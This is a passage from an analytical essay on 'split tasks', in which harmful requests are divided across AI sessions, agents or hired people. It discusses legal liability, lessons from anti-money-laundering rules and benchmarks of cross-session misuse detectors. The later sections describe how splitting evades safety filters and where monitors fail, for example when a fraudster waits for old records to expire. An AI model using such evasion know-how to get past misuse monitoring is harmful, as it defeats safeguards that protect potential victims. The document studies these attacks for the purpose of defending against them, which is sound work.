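A company can also try to avoid knowledge. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court dealt with a manufacturer that had copied a deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The court held that such willful blindness counts as knowledge if the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. *Global-Tech* was a civil patent case, but the court took the idea from criminal law, and criminal courts have since used its test.

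The fraudster already knows the purpose, so prosecutors need the test only for helpers, such as someone who sells verified accounts and deliberately avoids asking what buyers do with them. The bookkeeping firm would meet the test if a manager saw repeated warnings that account names didn't match, suspected fraud and switched the warnings off to keep payments moving. It would not meet the test if it had only forgotten to check.

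The test rewards AI providers for not analysing their logs. A provider that never does so has no belief about any particular account, so it is legally safer than one that finds a suspicious pattern and hesitates. The bank did not have this protection, because it had a legal duty to report and the jury could treat flagrant indifference to that duty as willful. AI providers have no comparable duty to report a split task, which is a good reason for legislators to create duties, whether to check customers as banks do or to act on what the logs show.

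### Making the splitting itself a crime

Before 1986, American customers who split up their cash had a reasonable defence. In *United States v. Anzalone* (1985), the First Circuit overturned the conviction of a customer who had bought about $100,000 worth of cheques, none for more than $10,000. Customers had no duty to tell the bank what they were doing, and the bank had committed no crime because it did not know the purchases were structured. Congress responded in 1986 by making structuring a crime in its own right.

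The Supreme Court narrowed the new offence in *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 and arrived with $100,000 in cash. When the casino told him it would have to report the payment, he used the cash to buy cheques for just under $10,000 each from several banks. The court reversed his conviction by five votes to four because the government had not proved that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement within the year. Prosecutors must still prove that a defendant split the money to evade a report, but they need not prove that the money came from crime or that the defendant knew splitting it was illegal.

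No equivalent crime exists for prompts. Such a crime would punish an instigator who divides a request to get around a provider's safeguards, and prosecutors would not have to wait for the harm or trace it. Krook proposes a similar offence of knowingly bypassing an AI system's guardrails, but acknowledges that it could burden people who do so for research. Fair warning is also a problem, because the $10,000 threshold is public and the same at every bank, while each provider has its own safeguards, keeps many of them secret and changes them without notice. A fraudster could also claim that researching a company and writing it a letter were separate jobs rather than parts of one divided request.

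Such a law would rarely apply to the other two parties, because the bookkeeping firm did not split up any request and the provider did not want to evade its own safeguards. But the American statute also covers people who assist in structuring, so an employee who coached a customer on dividing up a request might be liable under a law modelled on it.

### When the agent hires people

Krook mainly discusses agents that hire humans, whom he calls taskers. The platform RentAHuman already lets agents post jobs. In February 2026, one agent advertised for someone to meet its user at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. The same arrangement could hide a crime. In one of Krook's examples, an agent planning a terrorist attack hires different people to buy fertiliser, buy a backpack, rent storage space, find the venue of a big sporting event and buy tickets. Each job is legal, and someone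 who knows about only one of them is an innocent agent.

Krook considers five scenarios and asks in each whether the user, the agent, the developer and the tasker would be criminally liable. The agent never is, because it has no legal personality. The other answers are as follows:

| Scenario | User | Developer | Tasker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits a crime that the user didn't want | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
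| The user wants the crime | Yes | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several users instruct the agent together | Depends on intent | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Agents recruit further agents | Depends on intent | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Krook reports that, of the 20 combinations of actor and scenario, liability is clear in one, depends on knowledge, intent or negligence in ten, and is absent in nine. The paper's tables contain one "yes", eight conditional answers, two answers of "unlikely", one of "very unlikely" and eight of "no". These match Krook's totals only if the "unlikely" answers count as conditional and the "very unlikely" answer counts as no liability.

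The figure of nine also overstates the gap. Five of those combinations concern the agent itself, which nobody can punish in any scenario, and it is normal for only some participants in a crime to be guilty. The real gaps are crimes for which no person or company would be held responsible, which are most likely in the first and third scenarios when the tasker knew nothing.

These two gaps need different remedies. In the first scenario, no human intended the crime, so a legislature would have to change the law before courts could punish anyone. In the third, the user may well be guilty under existing law, but the police can't find them. Krook points out that the tasker may then be the only identifiable human, which gives the police a strong incentive to find a way to hold the tasker responsible. In the invoice case, that person might be whoever opened the bank account that received the money,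 perhaps an unwitting mule.

### Suing for the loss

A criminal conviction wouldn't necessarily repay the furniture maker. The United States has no general federal statute on civil aiding and abetting, so victims can't sue someone under federal law just for helping with a federal crime unless Congress has allowed it. Many states let victims sue people who aided a fraud, but generally only if the helper knew about it, and neither the bookkeeping firm nor the AI provider knew about this one. Other civil claims require less proof of state of mind. Peterson and Nolette (2025), in *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, expect that prosecutors, too, may turn more to civil statutes because they will struggle to prove criminal intent when an agent misbehaves.

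A claim in negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm. Under one well-known test of breach, leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the expected loss, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a phone call to the timber merchant costs the bookkeeping firm $10, one in 200 letters about new bank details is fraudulent and the invoice is for $8,000. The expected loss is $40, so the firm should have called. The provider handles far more letters, most of them harmless. If one in 20,000 is fraudulent, the expected loss is 40 cents, and a $10 review of each letter would be excessive. But if the provider finds the same account number in letters from twelve customers, and half of such clusters turn out to be fraud, the expected loss from each letter is $4,000. On these invented figures, the provider does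 not have to review every letter, but it must act on a pattern it has found.

The furniture maker would face other obstacles in suing the provider. Courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial loss between parties who have no contract or other special relationship. The provider could also argue that the fraudster's deliberate crime broke the chain of causation. Krook would allow developers that defence only against sophisticated attempts to get around good safeguards. In the invoice case, the fraudster had no safeguards to get around because each request looked ordinary. The furniture maker has a much better claim against the bookkeeping firm because they have a contract.

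Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. It is hard to apply to software, which is not an employee and can't commit a wrong of its own. California's AB 316 has addressed part of the problem since January 2026 by barring defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The bookkeeping firm could not use that defense in California, and the AI provider wouldn't need it because it would blame the fraudster.

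Srinivasan, writing on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, argues that laws like AB 316 are written for a single agent with a known developer. When one company's agent picks another company's agent mid-task, no human has chosen the combination, and a court may have no record to help it divide the fault. Srinivasan suggests that legislators require a log entry at every handover between agents. One option Srinivasan gives for dividing liability is to presume that the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless the developer can show otherwise. That presumption would help if the bookkeeping firm's reading agent picked a faulty text-recognition service, but not in the case of the letter, because the fraudster coordinated those agents by hand.

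In 2022 the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made a broken chain less of an obstacle to liability. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, they could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused what an AI system did, leaving the defendant to disprove it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It compensates only individuals, and not for purely financial loss, so the furniture maker would get nothing from it.

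### Logs and incident reports under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act creates duties that could produce evidence for victims, but it does not compensate them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of these duties because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Provision | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product-safety laws |
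| Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems must monitor them and keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months | The same dates |
| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to a national authority | 2 August 2026 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) notes that the Omnibus left the Act's general start date unchanged. The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, which requires providers to report incidents involving high-risk systems, but it did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The reporting duty therefore covers a category of system that does not yet legally exist, so Article 73 may have little practical effect before December 2027.

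Even then, none of the three articles is likely to help the furniture maker, because ordinary bookkeeping is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Where the log duty does apply, the six-month minimum is short for a split task. If someone waited seven months between the research and the letter, the research logs could already have been deleted.

Article 55 separately requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, as the European Commission (2025) explains in its draft guidance on Article 73. The chapter containing that duty has applied since August 2025, according to Holistic AI's *Article 113*. The duty might cover an incident like the 2025 espionage campaign, but probably not a single false invoice.

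### Hiding behind a process

Compensation would not settle whether anyone had behaved badly. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe a moral wrong that companies can commit when they let an automated system make decisions. In their example, a university department head wants to abolish a subject without facing its supporters. The head appoints a committee whose members all want to abolish it, and tells supporters who complain that the committee made the decision.

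By their definition, someone launders their agency when all of the following hold:

1. They are morally responsible for some area.
2. They ensure that another person, process or entity plays a part in causing what happens there.
3. They present it, openly or by implication, as having qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
4. This obscures how far they caused the outcome themselves.
5. As a result, they fail to account properly for what happened.

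The harm lies mostly in the last condition. For Rubel and colleagues, being responsible means that others can demand your reasons, and laundering prevents that. A head who set up the committee out of a sincere belief in democratic decisions might have reached the same outcome, but would have had no reasons to hide.

The idea distinguishes between two bookkeeping firms that lose the same sum. One gave the payment agent reasonable checks, explained them to the furniture maker and was deceived. The other removed the phone call to save money, advertised "AI-verified payments" and told the furniture maker after the loss that the system had approved the invoice. Only the second firm laundered its agency, and it would still owe an explanation even if its insurer repaid every dollar. The fraudster's wrong is different, because someone who hides their identity altogether isn't presenting the agents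 as a neutral process that made the decision.

On this account, moral responsibility also requires access to the relevant facts. The payment agent didn't have those facts when it caused the loss, so blaming it would be a mistake even if it were the kind of thing that can be blamed.

### Strict duties for people who didn't know

Krook proposes strict liability for developers whose agents cause systemic harm, by analogy with chemical companies that pollute waterways. Developers would be liable regardless of intent or carelessness. For users, he suggests a model like Britain's Animals Act 1971, which can make the keeper of a dangerous animal liable for what it does. Under either rule, a party that knew nothing about the purpose of a split task might have to pay for the harm, which looks unfair if people can be blamed only when they knew the relevant facts.

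Supporters reply that a strict duty is mainly a way to put the cost on whoever can prevent the harm, rather than a judgment of character. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this argument about accidents in 1970, proposing that the law find the "cheapest cost avoider". The bookkeeping firm fits that description well. It can call the merchant, insist that new bank details wait for approval and spread any remaining losses across its clients through its fees. It can do all this without knowing who sent the letter or which models wrote it. A strict duty also removes the firm's incentive not to look, since ignorance would no longer protect it.

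But this reply is only as strong as the precautions available to the person held liable. Krook would also apply strict liability to taskers where a risk is common knowledge. That may be fair to someone who forwards a large payment for a stranger, but the person who buys a backpack has nothing useful to check and no customers to share the cost with. A provider is somewhere in between. It can look for an account number that appears in twelve customers' letters, but it can do very little about a single request for a list of suppliers. If it had to pay for every fraud that began with such a request, it could protect itself only by charging everyone more, or by watching its customers closely and refusing much honest work.

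## View five: do not extend the banking model to AI

The fifth group sees banking as a warning. Its evidence comes mostly from research on banks, which have had decades to make customer checks and monitoring work. Banks can count money and follow it between accounts, yet they help recover very little of what criminals earn. The group expects AI providers to do worse at monitoring conversations and to harm innocent users in the process.

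### How much criminal money the authorities recover

Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, estimated that the rules affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal finances. In the calculation behind this, which Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes, authorities intercept about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal funds, or 0.1 percent. Banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion a year on compliance, over a hundred times what the authorities recover. *No Country for Dirty Money?* (Fracassi, Lee and Roukny, 2025) cites recovery estimates between 0.1 and 1.1 percent and direct costs of $200 billion to $400 billion.

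The weak point in any estimate of the success rate is the total amount laundered, which researchers have to estimate because successful laundering goes undetected. The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026) gives the United Nations range of $800 billion to $2 trillion a year. That range is 2 to 5 percent of a world economy of about $40 trillion, and the percentages date from 1998. In an economy of $100 trillion, the same percentages would give $2 trillion to $5 trillion. If the authorities recover $3 billion, their success rate is anywhere from 0.06 percent to almost 0.4 percent, depending on the total used.

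Estimates also differ in what they count, with some covering everything criminals earn, including cash that a drug dealer spends on groceries, and others only what criminals launder. *Can the AML system be evaluated without better data?* (Levi, Reuter and Halliday, 2018) concluded that no credible estimate of the total exists for the world or for single countries. Pol also calls the data poorly validated and the findings less than definitive.

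In the newest official figures, British authorities denied suspects a record £382.6 million in the year to March 2025, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). They did so by acting on requests from banks and other firms for clearance to handle money the firms suspected was criminal. The UK government's *Economic crime plan 2 outcomes progress report* puts the previous year's figure at £240.1 million. Nobody can calculate a recovery rate from these amounts without knowing the total amount of criminal money.

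Fracassi and colleagues tested whether anti-money-laundering rules reduce crime by comparing countries under evaluation by FATF, the body that sets the international standards, with countries that were not. FATF evaluates each country about once a decade on a schedule fixed in advance, and countries make most of their improvements in the three years that follow. Detected cases of money laundering rose by 31 percent, but drug trafficking, human trafficking, corruption and fraud showed no measurable change within four years. The researchers warn that crime data are noisy and that four years may be too short, so the result doesn't rule out an effect on crime, though it makes a large, quick one unlikely.

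### Why banks report too much

American regulators fine banks for failing to report launderers but not for reporting innocent customers. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, used a formal model to show how this imbalance can make the reports worthless. In the model, a bank examines a transfer, gets a signal that is either high (suspicious) or low, and decides whether to file a report. The government sees the report but not how strong the bank's suspicion was, and uses the report to decide how hard to investigate. The bank pays a fine if it did not report a transfer that the government proves was laundering.

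Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 transfers are laundering and that the signal is right 90 percent of the time. The signal is then high for 9 of the 10 laundering transfers and 99 of the 990 legitimate ones.

| What the bank reports | Reports | Criminal transfers among them | Chance that a reported transfer is criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only transfers with a high signal | 108 | 9 | 8.3 percent |
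| Every transfer | 1,000 | 10 | 1 percent |

If the bank reports everything, it pays for a thousand reports and investigators learn nothing from them, because the chance was already 1 percent.

A large enough fine makes reporting every transfer the bank's cheapest choice. After a low signal, the chance of laundering is 1 in 892. If the government would uncover one in ten unreported cases, not reporting such a transfer carries a 1 in 8,920 chance of a fine. If a report costs $50 to write, the bank saves money by reporting every low-signal transfer once the fine exceeds 8,920 × $50, or $446,000. The same calculation for a high signal gives $6,000. A fine between these amounts, if it is also high enough to make monitoring worthwhile, gets the bank to report only the suspicious transfers.

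Takáts therefore recommends lower fines or a fee for each report. The model even implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government investigates serious crimes harder, which already raises the bank's chance of being caught.

The evidence from the United States partly fits. Fines and reports rose steeply from the late 1990s, but prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. The 2001 terrorist attacks also changed law enforcement in many other ways, so the figures can't show that excessive reporting caused the decline.

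American reports have kept rising since. FinCEN received 4.3 million suspicious activity reports in the 2022 fiscal year and 4.7 million in 2024, or about 12,870 a day, along with 20.5 million reports of large cash transactions (FinCEN, 2025). *Where Dirty Money Stops*, by the law firm OlarteMoure, gives 4.8 million for 2025. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) gives a lower count of 4.1 million for the calendar year, also a record. British reports have levelled off, with 866,616 in the year to March 2025 against roughly 901,000 three years earlier, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*.

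More reports would be welcome if they led to more convictions, but *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?* (Jensen, Hansen and Rose, 2025) found no reliable link after allowing for fixed differences between countries and the general trend over time. The study compared reports from 28 European Union countries between 2006 and 2014 with convictions in the years after. Before those adjustments, reports and convictions rose together, though each extra report added less. Compliance officers at several banks also told the researchers about filing "defensive reports" to protect the bank.

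*The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) examined banks in Italy that the authorities inspected in 2012 and 2013. The banks filed more reports afterwards, mainly when the inspectors had taken some action against them, and the increase included high-quality reports. Gara and colleagues also describe a study comparing the Netherlands and the United States after both gave banks more discretion over what to report. Only the Dutch reports became more informative, which the study attributes to Dutch supervisors' preference for educating banks over punishing them. Pressure on banks doesn't have to make them file too many uninformative reports, though American fines may well have pushed them that way.

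American officials have moved somewhat towards the critics' view. JD Supra reported that Treasury officials now say the rules too often measure success by the volume of paperwork. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed that once a bank has properly set up its programme, its regulators could take certain kinds of action only over the most serious failures in running it.

The previous section suggested that legislators give AI providers a duty to act on their logs. If that duty came with heavy fines for missed frauds and none for false reports, a provider would have good reason to report every customer who asked for a supplier profile and then a letter about bank details. It could also have a model write the reports. If that cut the cost of each report from $50 to 50 cents, the fine at which reporting everything pays would drop from $446,000 to $4,460. Takáts warned that technology would make reports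 cheaper for banks and so encourage crying wolf.

### Customers whom banks turn away

A bank that could face a large fine over a small customer can protect itself by closing the account. It can also drop a whole class of customers at once, which bankers call de-risking. George Pavlidis, whose work is summarised in The Regulatory Review, argues that banks and regulators often take disproportionate measures, such as dropping higher-risk clients and placing heavy demands on nonprofits. Financial institutions also commonly cut ties with entire low-income countries. South Sudan struggles to get international finance because it can't meet FATF's recommendations, according to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025).

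These accounts describe the practice but do not measure how many honest customers it affects. But American regulators seem to accept there is a problem, because they expect their 2026 proposals to reduce the number of low-risk customers who lose access to banking over false flags.

The risk indicators can disadvantage some people more than others. Official guidance treats a new account held by a foreigner as a warning sign. Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*, point out that this describes international students and temporary residents, who have short account histories and send money across borders for ordinary reasons. The team assigned a country to each account in one of Altman and colleagues' simulated datasets, inferring it mainly from the name of the account's bank. They then trained several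 detectors and measured how much the alarms depended on the country itself and how much on the behaviour associated with it. The detectors whose accuracy improved most with the added information also tended to be the most unfair. Because the countries were artificial, the experiment shows how such bias can arise in a detector but not how much of it exists at real banks.

Innocent AI users can also look like criminals. A timber merchant who has just moved abroad might open a new AI account, pay for it with a foreign card, ask which local companies buy timber, and want help writing to customers about new bank details in a language the merchant speaks badly. All of this is normal for a newcomer, but nearly all of it matches the invoice fraud. Security testers ask the same questions as intruders, and people who hide their location for privacy look like people who hide it for fraud. If a provider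 earns $20 a month from such an account, an hour of a reviewer's time costs more than the account brings in, so closing it is cheaper than reviewing it. Judging by how banks behave, providers would probably close such accounts if they faced similar penalties.

### What a conversation reveals

People often explain their reasons to a chatbot because they want better answers, whereas someone looking at their payments has to guess. A bank record shows that a person paid a clinic $200, but a conversation with an AI system may include the symptoms, the diagnosis the person fears and whom they haven't told. A bank can see that a furniture maker pays its timber bill late, while the company's AI provider may have a draft letter dismissing half the staff.

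Monitoring makes this more serious because it requires the provider to keep conversations. To connect a request for a supplier profile with the fraudster's request for a letter months later, the provider must still have the first request. Since it can't know in advance which conversations will matter, it must also keep everything its honest customers wrote in the same period.

Once a record exists, people can use it for other purposes. A dishonest employee can read it, a hacker can steal it, and a government can demand it. In May 2025 a federal court in New York, hearing the *New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. The court lifted most of the order that October, but until then the order overrode the choices of users who had no part in the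 lawsuit.

Civil-liberties objections to bank monitoring predate chatbots. Judge and Kashyap (2024), writing about the American system, say it can impinge on civil liberties in ways that often aren't apparent, and that public debate about it is extremely limited. Secrecy may be one reason. Banks are not allowed to disclose information about their alarms, as Jensen and Iosifidis note, so a customer under suspicion usually has no chance to explain. Takáts mentions that Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate and Senate leader, was once falsely reported for money laundering. Marginal Revolution goes further than most critics and argues that the main laws should be scrapped because they make banks spy on their customers for the government.

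An AI provider with a similar duty would report conversations rather than transactions. People who knew this might stop asking about a bankruptcy, an abusive partner or a crime they witnessed. A mistaken report could also show the police a customer's private thoughts on matters unrelated to the suspicion, whereas a bank's mistaken report exposes a payment.

### Protecting the place where the harm lands

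If monitoring conversations achieves little and has serious drawbacks, defenders can focus on where the harm would occur. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience is particularly attractive against split tasks because a fraudster can divide the preparation among any number of agents, but the parts must still come together somewhere to do damage.

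In the invoice case, the separate steps all lead to the payment, where a call to the timber merchant or a bank's check on the account name could stop the fraud. Against an intrusion like the 2025 espionage campaign, a company can install software updates promptly. An update that removes a vulnerability stops the attack regardless of whether one agent or fifty sub-agents were looking for it, on a monitored service or an unmonitored open-weight model. For a physical attack, the check should happen at the sale of dangerous materials. In Krook's example, where an agent hires different people to prepare a terrorist attack, a seller of fertiliser can ask what the buyer grows, while the sale of a backpack reveals nothing about the plan.

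This approach largely avoids the question of who was responsible for the task, because a blocked payment leaves no loss to assign. When a defence fails, the law can assign the loss to whoever ran it. Since October 2024, British rules have generally required the sender's and the recipient's banks to split the cost of repaying up to £85,000 to people and very small businesses whom fraudsters have tricked into making a domestic bank transfer. The victim doesn't have to find the fraudster first, and the banks have a reason to improve their checks.

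Resilience has its own gaps. Some harms, such as the publication of a stolen medical file, have no convenient checkpoint where they can be stopped. Hospitals and small firms are often slow to install updates, and a busy owner can ignore a warning about a mismatched name. Resilience also puts the burden on potential victims, who must defend themselves against everyone. The fraudster loses nothing when one attempt fails and can try the next furniture maker, so there may be many attempts if nobody traces the failed ones.

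### Deterrence, existing logs and narrower monitoring

Defenders of the banking model object that recovery figures leave out its main benefit. Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023) argues that anti-money-laundering rules work like a tax on crime, because they force criminals to move money in more expensive ways. It draws on a study of six operations that carried drug money in cash from the Netherlands to Colombia between 2003 and 2011. A typical load was €300,000. The organisers paid about 3 percent to change small notes into €500 notes, 2 to 3 percent to the courier and 0.5 percent for flights. Including management, losses and profit, smuggling the cash cost 10 to 15 percent of its value, or €30,000 to €45,000 a load. A bank transfer would have cost around 0.5 percent, or €1,500.

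This is evidence that some criminals pay heavily to avoid banks. It is much weaker evidence about crime as a whole, because the police had caught all six operations and the original study described its explanation for the choice of cash as highly speculative. A cost of 15 percent may also be easy to bear in a trade as profitable as cocaine. *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025), a long review of the research, found no evidence that laundering is becoming more difficult or expensive. Criminals may also move instead of stopping. The University of Colorado Boulder (2026) describes research by the economist Alessandro Peri and colleagues on how rules in one part of the world can push laundering into another.

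The case that reports help investigators is stronger, and Nazzari and Reuter accept it. In nearly 80 percent of investigations by the criminal branch of the US tax agency, the main subject appeared in suspicious activity reports, according to Accounting Today's *IRS-CI uses bank filings in nearly all investigations*. Investigators who already have a suspect therefore often find something on file. The figure doesn't show how many cases the reports started, because with more than four million reports a year, many suspects would appear in one anyway. Having something on file would help considerably with split tasks, since in the furniture maker's case nobody can trace the letter back to its author.

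A second objection is that AI providers already have the conversations, so analysing them takes little further privacy from users. Some providers clearly do have them. Anthropic, for example, could map the espionage campaign from its own records. But users' privacy also depends heavily on how long a provider keeps conversations and who reads them. A provider that deletes conversations after a month has nothing older to hand over, but it would if the law required it to watch accounts for a year. A duty to report would also send the authorities material that had previously stayed with one company.

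The most promising compromise is to monitor only for a few severe harms, such as attacks on power grids or help with biological weapons. Most conversations would not be reported, but software would still have to scan them all, and most alarms for very rare crimes are false. This compromise also would not protect the furniture maker, who would have to rely on the phone call and the bank's check on the account name.

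The history of banking gives some reason to doubt that such a limit would last. Several amendments have expanded the American law of 1970, and suspicious activity reports were introduced only in 1996. When Ferwerda (2018) asked European policymakers, practitioners and prosecutors what anti-money laundering policy was for, their answers included reducing crime, confiscating assets, fighting drugs, fighting tax evasion and complying with FATF's recommendations. A monitoring system with that many purposes has no obvious limit, so a law that restricted AI monitoring to severe harms would have to name those harms and bar the use of the records for anything else.

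## Can a split task be told from ordinary work?

Supporters and critics of monitoring disagree partly about privacy and partly about whether a provider that reads all of a user's sessions together can tell a split task from honest work. Researchers have been testing this since 2025. In two of the tests, the best detectors caught about three quarters of the split tasks, many more than checks on single sessions did. But about half the cases in those tests were attacks. Offenders are presumably much rarer among a provider's customers, and if so, most of the people flagged by even a detector that seldom makes mistakes will be innocent.

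### From single requests to whole histories

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduced Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, a method for generating test questions about biology and computer security. A stateful defence remembers earlier requests. A question qualified only if safety-trained models refused it, weak models without safeguards usually got it wrong, and strong models willing to answer it agreed on the answer. These filters matter because nobody needs to split a question that a strong model will answer directly or a weak one can answer alone. About 1 percent of the candidates qualified, leaving 50 biology questions and a smaller set on computer security.

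The team had a small model split these questions into harmless-looking requests. It did the same with questions from an older test that leading models answer freely. The detector then had to work out which kind of question each request came from. This is harder than telling apart requests on unrelated subjects, because the innocent requests cover similar subjects to the others.

Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, scored 0.60 at ranking single harmful requests above innocent ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After training on a fifth of the requests, it scored 0.76. The same training raised its score from 0.71 to 0.89 on jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into answering the whole harmful question. Split requests therefore remained harder to spot than jailbreaks.

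The team then judged whole users. The system scores every request a user makes and keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious in a buffer, however old they are. A model reads the whole buffer and decides whether the user is harmful. If the system kept only the latest requests, a few weeks of ordinary use would push out the suspicious ones.

Judging all of a user's requests together, instead of one at a time, raised the small filter's score only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised the score of a larger model, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was much better at identifying how several requests fit together, so current models, which are far stronger, may well gain more. For every detector tested, though, false alarms rose considerably when harmful requests made up a smaller part of a user's history.

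Detection looks easier when the whole task is in one conversation. For *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 records of simulated agents, including 582 split tasks and 583 innocent counterparts. A monitor given the conversation so far scored 0.96. One given only the agent's current message still scored 0.90, probably because the agent takes a step that is harmful by itself in many of these conversations.

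Pramod and colleagues' monitors were much worse at timing. The researchers wanted the first alarm to come between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. With the best design, this happened in 49.5 percent of split tasks. Most of the other alarms came too early, often at preparatory steps that did no direct harm. When an early alarm goes off, the provider may have seen only things that an honest customer would also have done, even if the alarm looks right once the harm is known.

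### Magnet's list of capabilities

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) describe a detector that tracks what a user has obtained rather than what the user seems to want. They argue that stated purposes are easy to fake, but the user's stated reason for requesting a letter doesn't change the fact that they now have it.

Experts first write a list of capabilities, meaning things a session can produce, and note which of them each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's output and answers yes or no for each capability, which gives a row of ones and zeros. Magnet combines a user's rows by taking their union, so a capability that has appeared once stays on the record. If *V* is the set of capabilities the user has accumulated and *R* the set that an attack requires, Magnet raises an alarm when

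|*V* ∩ *R*| / |*R*| ≥ *θ*,

where *θ* is a threshold the provider chooses. Suppose an expert had listed three capabilities for invoice fraud and set *θ* at two thirds. A fraudster's account might look like this:

| Session | Profile of a company's suppliers | Invoice in a supplier's name | Letter about new bank details | Union so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Research on the furniture maker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
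| 2. A question about income tax | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| 3. More research on the furniture maker | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 of 3 |
| 4. Invoice and letter | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3, alarm |

The tax question and the repeated research don't change the score, so they can't hide the pattern. But a real timber merchant who looked up a customer's other suppliers and later changed banks would also score three out of three, because the list doesn't record who owns the new account.

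Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios. One judged each session separately, and the other picked out a user's 20 most suspicious messages and judged them together. They describe the test set as balanced. If that means 168 attacks and 168 innocent cases, the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of cases, shown in the last two columns:

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | Attacks caught | False alarms |
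|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6 percent | 96.2 percent | 61.0 percent | 75 | 3 |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0 percent | 94.5 percent | 81.8 percent | 121 | 7 |
| Magnet | 75.0 percent | About 95.5 percent | 84.0 percent | 126 | 6 |

Combining sessions clearly helps, but Magnet's lead over the 20-message detector, five attacks and one false alarm, is too small to show that a list of capabilities works better than a selection of messages.

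The test covers two kinds of harm, phishing and making an incendiary device. It assumes that each attacker uses one user ID, and Magnet can find only attacks whose components an expert has listed in advance. The innocent cases are also a weakness. Isak and Dressman took them from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and from failed attacks. Most ChatGPT conversations look nothing like phishing, so few of these cases test Magnet on honest work that resembles an attack. The failed attacks count as innocent, although a provider might want to be alerted to them. Pramod and colleagues had a similar difficulty with agents that refused at the first harmful step. With most models, their monitors flagged 28 to 48 percent of those conversations, and each flag counted as a false alarm.

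Because the union keeps every past entry, innocent users also accumulate capabilities. Suppose each session of an ordinary office worker has a 1 in 200 chance of producing each of the three items in the invoice example, independently of the others. After ten sessions, the chance that the worker has produced all three is about 1 in 8,500. After 500 sessions, it is 77 percent. Isak and Dressman added innocent sessions to attackers' histories and found that the detectors still worked fairly well, but that doesn't test what happens to an innocent customer over two years. A provider could let old entries expire, but it would then miss a fraudster who waits for them to expire between steps.

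### Honest work that resembles an attack

The CSTM-Bench benchmark in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) separates easy innocent cases from hard ones. Each scenario is a series of sessions with a company's agent, whose written instructions state what it must not do. There are 26 attacks, 14 plainly innocent scenarios and 14 innocent ones that resemble attacks. The attacks come in two versions, and more of the individual sessions look harmless in the second.

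| What the detector reads | Attacks caught, first version | Attacks caught, second version | Plainly innocent cases flagged | Attack-like innocent cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All sessions at once | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| A selection of up to 50 messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

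Giving the model every message did not help. The sessions fit easily into its context, but the signs of an attack got lost among routine messages. The detector that read only a selection of messages did best, but it still flagged 21 percent of the innocent cases that resembled attacks, compared with none of the plain ones. A false-alarm rate therefore means little unless we know what kinds of innocent cases were in the test.

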